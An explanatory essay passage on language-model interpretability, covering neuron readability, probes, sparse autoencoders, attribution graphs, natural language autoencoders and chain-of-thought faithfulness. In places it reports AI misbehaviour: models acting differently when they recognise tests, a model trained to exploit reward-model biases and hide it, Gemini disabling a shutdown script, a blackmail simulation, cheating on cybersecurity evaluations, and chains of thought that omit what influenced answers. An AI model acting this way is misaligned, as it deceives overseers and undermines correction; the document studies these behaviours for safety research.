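The 2023 project, which Cammarata started while he worked at OpenAI, had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron. It scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which is about 0.3% of the neurons. So even within that project, the share of neurons counted as interpretable depended heavily on the cut-off. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, so a low score could reflect a bad explanation of a readable neuron.

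The 70% figure is for the same model but measures something different. A neuron can have one main meaning even if no short description predicts its activations well. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the result by only about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the judging.

The 90% figure is also for a different model and a different unit. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two ends the neuron's poles and counts them separately. A neuron with one clear job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would therefore count as two successes, though it might be classed as polysemantic if whole neurons were counted. He estimates that about another 7% of poles have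 two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend heavily on his choices, particularly on how far down to count weak activations. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* but weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judges the work a solid contribution but says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. He seems clearly right, since a fair comparison would apply the 2023 scoring and the 2026 judging to the same neurons.

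### The objections

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular-addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

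The "iy" neuron shows why the standard matters. Someone who knows that it responds to "iy" and "diy" would not predict that it also responds to "do it yourself" but not, say, to "home improvement". The account of how the neuron developed is useful for explaining the inputs already found, but much less useful for predicting the next one.

Cammarata thinks the exact count hardly matters and that people should ask why things share a neuron. He would count a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This is a reasonable answer about superposition, because a person can learn related meanings but could only memorise arbitrary ones. It is a weaker defence of the 90% figure, which is the number most readers will remember.

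He also revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that in the new version he says neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This is a concession, because if the neuron were simply a V detector, "cats and cars" would have been a mistake. Now both descriptions are partly right, and the V shape mainly explains why one neuron responds to both cats and cars.

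Another objection is that explaining individual neurons does not explain the network. According to Head Topics, Nanda holds that researchers must also explain how neurons connect to form circuits. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton likewise stresses circuits over individual units. In the original staircase network, for example, the output h₁ − 2h₂ turns the lamp on when exactly one switch is up. If the output were h₁ − h₂, the same two neurons would turn it on when at least one switch is up. Someone could therefore understand both neurons perfectly and still not know which rule the network follows.

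Nanda's worry about safety follows from this. As Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active with a neuron for socks. The example is a joke, but a list of what each neuron means would not rule out a dangerous combination like it.

The essay also considers circuits. Cammarata describes neurons as "control flow", meaning that a neuron often lets some signals through and blocks others. He argues that each neuron's explanation constrains the explanations of the neurons around it, as in a crossword. If so, neurons should get easier to explain as more of them are explained. That is plausible if most of the explanations are right, but wrong ones also constrain their neighbours, and he calls his hopes for the whole network highly speculative.

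Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, complained that the essay offered no rigorous evaluation. Cammarata had called it an informal essay and a working hypothesis, described the audits as preliminary, and promised a technical companion paper.

### The companion paper

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% figure. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" according to the job it does, instead of asking whether the texts that activate it have something in common. This answers part of the objection about circuits and makes it less subjective whether a neuron has "one meaning".

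They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their summary gives no percentage to compare with the essay's 90%.

The paper also supports focusing mainly on strong activations. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range.

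To test their descriptions, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write down what each one does. Another model then used the descriptions for three tasks:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting these simulated values in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
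- It wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

This is much better evidence than the essay's percentages, because the descriptions had to work on new cases. The 95% is the least impressive of the three results, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. A description could pass that test and still be wrong about whether the neuron also responds to Utah. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test, and the simulation still left more than a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

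### Evidence from other groups

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how neurons affect the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by when it is active, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

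They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so information can be distributed without being scrambled. Their 1% is a share of occasions, not of neurons, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's figures either.

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) gives evidence against reading neurons singly. In a middle layer of Qwen3.8-27B, it finds few neurons that belong mainly to one topic, one language or one "archetype", a recurring kind of situation such as a tipping point. Most contribute to many of each, and the distinctions lie in which neurons are active together. A neuron could still have one clear job. A V-shape neuron, for example, would be active for both animals and vehicles, so a map drawn by topic would count it as shared. But the finding does show that even a neuron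 with one clear job may reveal little about what a text is about unless one also looks at the others.

Researchers have also had some success with groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. On 10.3% of new prompts, sets of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. The behaviours included copying, arithmetic and grammatical agreement. No such set passed on the other prompts, which suggests that being able to read some neurons is still far from being able to follow the model's computation.

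### How much of the opacity lies with the observer

Cammarata writes that polysemanticity "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He lists five possible causes: bad tools, bad explanations based on those tools, a network that learned poorly, recursive generalization and superposition. The first two are faults of the observer, so better tools and explanations would remove the opacity without changing the network.

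GPT-2 XL is the clearest case of this. Its weights were the same in 2026 as in 2023, so no change in the network can account for the rise from 1.7% to about 70%. Better tools and a more lenient standard each explain part of it, but nobody has measured how much. In InceptionV1, by contrast, part of the opacity was in the model itself, because Cammarata had to change the architecture and retrain the network before nearly all of its late neurons became easy to interpret. "Already clean" fairly describes his retrained version but somewhat overstates how clean the original was.

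Some neurons are hard to read partly because observers don't recognize what they respond to or have no word for it. In one language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali pointed to "pr" too. Another neuron tracks the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. Probably no language has a word for that feeling, but a sentence can describe it. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that some neurons might represent single concepts that people have no words for.

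If Cammarata is right about most neurons, researchers can study a network directly, and the main remaining obstacles are its size and the ways its neurons combine. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, so AI agents will have to do most of the reading. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, and the 2–4% of poles not yet understood amount to roughly 65,000 to 130,000. Anyone hoping to rule out a hidden behaviour would have to account for those.

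If superposition is common, reading neurons one at a time will fail however good the tools are, because the groupings have no underlying meaning to discover. But the network could still be understood. In the example with five features, a person who knows the five directions can read the two neurons without error whenever the picture contains only one thing. The difficulty would be finding the right directions in a large model, so this too would be a case of people not yet understanding the network.

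The evidence so far supports Cammarata's narrower claim that researchers gave up on neurons too early. It doesn't establish that networks never use superposition, and Tigges and colleagues don't claim this. Readable neurons have been moderately useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

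## What interpretability methods recover and how their findings are tested

Researchers have several alternatives to reading neurons one at a time. Most start from an activation vector, the list of activations that one layer produces at one token. A linear probe checks the vector for one chosen property, and a sparse autoencoder splits it into parts. An attribution graph links such parts into a route from question to answer, and a natural language autoencoder describes the vector in English. Any of these methods can be wrong, so researchers test findings by intervention, changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

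### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher picks beforehand, such as whether a text is in French. The researcher runs the model on texts in known languages, records the vector h for each one, and fits a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

The list w has one weight per activation, b is a constant, and a positive score means French. Suppose the layer has three neurons and the fitting gives w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1. A text with activations (1, 0.5, 1) scores 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1, so the probe classifies it as French. A text with activations (2, 1, 0) scores 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the probe classifies it as not French.

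A probe takes little enough computation to run on every token. But it can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for, and it may detect the wrong one. If most of the French texts used to train a probe for French were recipes, it might have learned to detect recipes. And, as with the probes of AlphaZero, even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

To test that, researchers add a multiple of a direction such as w to the activations, or subtract it, and see what the model does. They call this steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, mainly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this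 is a test". When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. A rise like this could also be a side effect of disturbing the model, so a good experiment includes a control, such as subtracting a random direction of the same size.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It is a small network that turns the vector h into a longer list f, then rebuilds h from f:

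f = ReLU(A h + c)

h′ = D f + d

Training sets the numbers in A, c, D and d to minimise:

‖h − h′‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero, and λ sets its strength. Each entry of f has its own direction in D, so the output is a short list of directions that add up to roughly the original vector.

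In the example with five features in two neurons, a picture of a cat gives the activations (1, 0). An autoencoder that has found the five directions can describe this as 1 × cat or as 1.62 × car + 1.62 × lemon, which adds up to the same two numbers. The penalty favours 1 × cat because its total is smaller. The penalty can also cause a mistake. A picture of a cat and a flute gives (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly 0.62 × car. The description with the smallest total therefore reproduces the activations perfectly but includes a car that isn't in the picture.

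The directions have no labels after training, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a label. Researchers can then test the label by changing that direction's activation and watching the output.

The method also leaves out whatever the short list fails to rebuild. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing one layer's activations with the rebuilt version. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That was a rough extrapolation, but at the end of 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still reported a significant error that showed no sign of going away.

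### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size. They then applied sparse autoencoders to the resulting networks, which could no longer predict text and had no learned computation to interpret.

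For each autoencoder, a separate language model wrote labels for 100 entries. The model then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the entry. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred.

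Entries from a random network may be easy to find and label because the network scrambles a given word in much the same way each time. An entry can therefore respond to "snow" even though the network has learned nothing about snow. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each entry. In trained networks, but not in random ones, entries became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things.

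The smallest random models, however, scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and in an earlier study of chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Still, a good label score is weak evidence that a feature came from training. A successful intervention is much better evidence, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to change.

### Disappointing results on practical tasks

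Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately from equally short lists of features. Nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions had to be for any practical purpose. The team learned more when it used the autoencoders for specific tasks.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that one prediction was mostly false, namely that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary probe. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than a simple steering direction at making Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave as if it were not in a test.

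Sparse autoencoders worked better for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as models' internal representations of whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that researchers who already know what to study should build a dataset for it, and that sparse autoencoders are mainly useful before that point. This seems sensible, but it gives sparse autoencoders a much smaller role than turning any activation vector into a readable list.

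### A two-step question in an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder shows what is present in a layer, but not what caused it. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs in 2025 to trace these causes for one prompt at a time. They first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what those layers do using a small number of readable features. They then run the prompt and calculate the links between features:

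contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

Researchers hold fixed which earlier tokens each attention head draws on so that the contributions add up. Finally, they remove the weakest links and group similar features.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use one of these graphs as a model of good practice. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows roughly this route:

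1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital city.
3. The two groups together make "Austin" the most likely answer.

The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly takes a shortcut.

The graph is only a hypothesis, since the model might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The researchers therefore suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been irrelevant to the answer, changing them should not have produced the capital of California.

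An attribution graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, and the substitute model's features don't capture all of the original model's activity. In 2025 Anthropic said that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. Its researchers estimated that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

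Šekrst and Geld raise the possibility that the readable features belong only to the transcoder. Training rewards it for matching the original model's outputs, and two different processes can produce the same outputs, as the Clock and the Pizza do. But the original model produced "Sacramento" when the researchers intervened, and a misleading transcoder would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. The intervention reduces the problem without removing it, as Šekrst and Geld accept.

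### Turning activations into English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to get descriptions that people can read without studying features. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the model under study:

1. Run the original model on a text and record the vector h from one layer at one token.
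2. Insert h into the first copy, the verbaliser, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a vector h′.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring h′ closer to h, and reward the verbaliser more the closer the two are.

This objective does not reward a description for being true or even readable. When the researchers started from exact copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of texts, and later penalised the verbaliser for writing very differently from how it wrote after that stage. To get the summaries, they prompted Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text, which they admit introduces unknown biases.

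They measure success as the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

share = 1 − (average squared error of h′) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the share is 0.7. The share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the share only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code the two copies could have developed.

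The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model had written anything, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of these lines were odd.

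Another edit gives stronger evidence because the edited text didn't mention the new output. Opus 4.6 had instructions offering a reward for even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the experiment doesn't seem to work on the publicly available version.

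The descriptions also helped researchers find a problem in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the text indicated this. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

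Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

The method also reads only one layer and doesn't show how the model computed the information in it. Each vector takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which parts to read.

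### Identifying without explaining

A description can allow a perfect reconstruction and still be false. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right man at a party even if his glass contains water. According to Šekrst and Geld, a reconstructor likewise needs only enough information to identify the right vector. Its success therefore doesn't show that the description explains what the vector does in the model.

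Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones, so a false claim can improve the reconstruction if it is about roughly the right subject.

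The distinction matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had allowed to be used for training. The figure rose when researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the figure would change in the same ways if the model were representing that the prompt looked artificial, without knowing that it was being tested.

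They seem to be right that neither reconstruction nor these comparisons show that the model holds a belief. Their objection is weaker when the method is used to find leads. Finding the faulty training data, for example, didn't depend on whether the model "believed" that the user was Russian. The researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, then confirmed the fault by other means.

### An audit for a planted motive

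In a more demanding test, an auditor had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting behaviours looked unrelated to each other. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

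The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use interpretability tools. It succeeded if it found the common cause, which was that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with natural language autoencoders, without access to the training data behind the motive. Without them, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

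This is real progress on a hard task, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six runs. Repeating the audit helps only partly. If each run independently has a 12% chance of success, 20 runs have a 92% chance of at least one success, but someone would have to pick out any correct reports from about 18 wrong ones.

It is also unclear how much the verbaliser read from the activations, because the researchers built it from a copy of the planted model, whose weights already contained traces of the invented study. They interpret the result as drawing out knowledge the model already had. That is enough for an audit, since a company can copy its own model, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the descriptions accurately reflect a particular vector.

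Whether natural language autoencoders helped also depended on which data the auditor could search. When it could search only the pretraining documents, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoders gave no further benefit. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly looked there instead, and the autoencoders raised its success rate. Descriptions from a method trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

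### Which questions about circuits are hard to compute

Some questions about a network may be too hard for any tool to answer reliably. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. They studied networks made of plain layers, like the staircase-light network.

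Adolfi and colleagues studied whether some set of at most k neurons can produce a network's output on a particular input without the others. A single set can be checked quickly by switching off the other neurons and running the network, but 100 neurons form about 10³⁰ different sets. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method guaranteed to work on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is believed to be even harder.

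Many of the questions stay hard even when features such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit are small, and many stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

More modest questions can be easy to answer. A researcher could switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The remaining circuit gives the original output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs. The circuit may include many unnecessary neurons, but it can be a useful starting point.

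The hardness results show that no fast method works on every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. But the hard networks might be unlike any that training produces. Similarly, engineers checking chip designs routinely use software to decide whether millions of yes-or-no conditions can all be true at once, even though that problem is NP-hard. Gao and colleagues also found small circuits in their sparse language models, though they had no guarantee that these were the smallest.

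Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases either. The results are a good reason to distrust any tool claimed to find the smallest circuit in every model. They don't prove that large models are unintelligible, because people might still be able to understand a circuit once someone had found it.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress towards it had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and elsewhere. Models had also become harder to reverse-engineer, because they now write long chains of thought, use tools and act over many steps. Interventions can be misleading too. When researchers remove one component, others sometimes take over its function, so the removed component can seem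 less important than it was.

The team now starts with a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. In one case, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

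The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Nanda's team is more cautious in writing. They call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, don't ask everyone to stop working on it, and can't rule out that it would work with more time and money.

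A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do. This disagreement is hard to settle with the available evidence. Nanda's own work on modular addition aimed to understand a tiny network completely, and it remains one of the clearest examples of a full explanation. But nobody has yet explained a whole large model this fully.

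Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models into readable components and explain how they interact, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehave, including when they attacked real computer systems. New models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a visible chain of thought, so people who read only its text may miss more of its reasoning.

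Translating activations into text has been more tractable, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. He doesn't think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that sometimes raises a false alarm can still be useful if someone checks the alarm by another method. The absence of an alarm is much harder to interpret. In an Anthropic simulation that tested whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs in the activations than in the written text that the model suspected a test. They had read the activations for only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each answer, and usually missed the passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

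## Whether a system's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

People can also read a language model's own account of how it reached an answer. This takes far less work than decoding activations, and the account is already in plain language. But the account is another output of the same network, so it needs checking too.

How far a model's account of its reasoning can be trusted depends a lot on when the model wrote it. A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and uses each token as input for the next, so the text can be part of how it reaches the answer. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so it can only describe, accurately or not, how the model got there.

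A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while a plausible one only has to convince the reader. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but judging faithfulness also requires evidence about the model.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a plausible but unfaithful account of its own arithmetic. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at around 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

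When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is a correct way to get 95, but the graph shows no such step.

The researchers suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add because training rewarded correct sums, whatever process produced them. Training did not require the model's explanations to match the way it adds.

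The model's design doesn't rule out an accurate report. Attention heads can draw on activations from earlier tokens, so some of the numbers the model computed while adding are still available when it writes the explanation.

If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, it could have read "6 + 9 = 15" back and used it. The same words would then have been faithful, at least at that level of detail. The model would still have worked out 6 + 9 in a way the text doesn't describe.

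### Whether models mention hints

Researchers can test a chain of thought without looking inside the model. They add something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the addition.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two early chatbot models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, mentioned biases in their prompts when explaining their answers. Some prompts contained several worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and of 426 such explanations that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias.

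Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason in writing. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since a model that ignored the hint had nothing to report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed account is not a sign of a faithful one.

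*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that included one. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

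The kind of hint also mattered, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. Models acknowledged being swayed by a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but by hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

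A simple keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be so, but an answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will often not learn that the hint influenced it.

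Chains of thought can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models for contradictory answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one probably came after the conclusion. Models trained to reason in writing did better on such tests, but not perfectly.

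### What models leave out in practical work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found similar omissions in cybersecurity tasks, which are less artificial than a multiple-choice test with a planted hint. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI put five leading models through 475 runs each, and all five sometimes broke the rules, for example by looking up answers online. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that the models' chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the rule-breaking either.

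AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. A false or incomplete account is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false or incomplete, and a test that compares words with actions can't show what the speaker knows.

Reading a model's activations sometimes reveals what its text leaves out. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case in which researchers tampered with a code tool so that it gave Claude Opus 4.6 the result 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491, which it had worked out for itself, and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different result. A user who read the answer would not have known that the tool was broken.

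The Decoder also reports on 16 evaluations in which Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. In ten of them, the descriptions showed such signs more than 5% of the time, while the model's written text hardly ever did. But the descriptions get general topics right only about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers 24% of the time, so it isn't obvious which to believe when they disagree with the written reasoning.

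### Why long reasoning has to be written down

A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, because picking the hinted option takes very little computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that when a task is too long for a model to complete without writing out steps, the written text has to contain part of the real reasoning.

The argument depends on how transformers work. While a model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model has 60 layers that can each do one step. The model can complete at most 60 steps before it has to write a token and take it in again at the first layer. The chain of steps must therefore pass through the text at least 16 times.

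The argument about layers shows that the text carries information the model needs, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned from human writing how people use words. That seems a reasonable default, but it is an observation about today's models and is much less firm than the argument about layers.

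A model might write down its reasoning because the task is too long to complete without doing so, or merely because it tends to. Hint experiments mostly measure this tendency. A model that mentions only 25% of the hints it uses could still write down most of its working on a hard mathematics problem, because it would otherwise fail.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depended on its chain of thought by changing the chain of thought. Young describes experiments on earlier Claude models in which researchers cut it short or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend much on the written reasoning. How often the answer changed varied widely between tasks, as one would expect if models need the written reasoning for some tasks and not for others.

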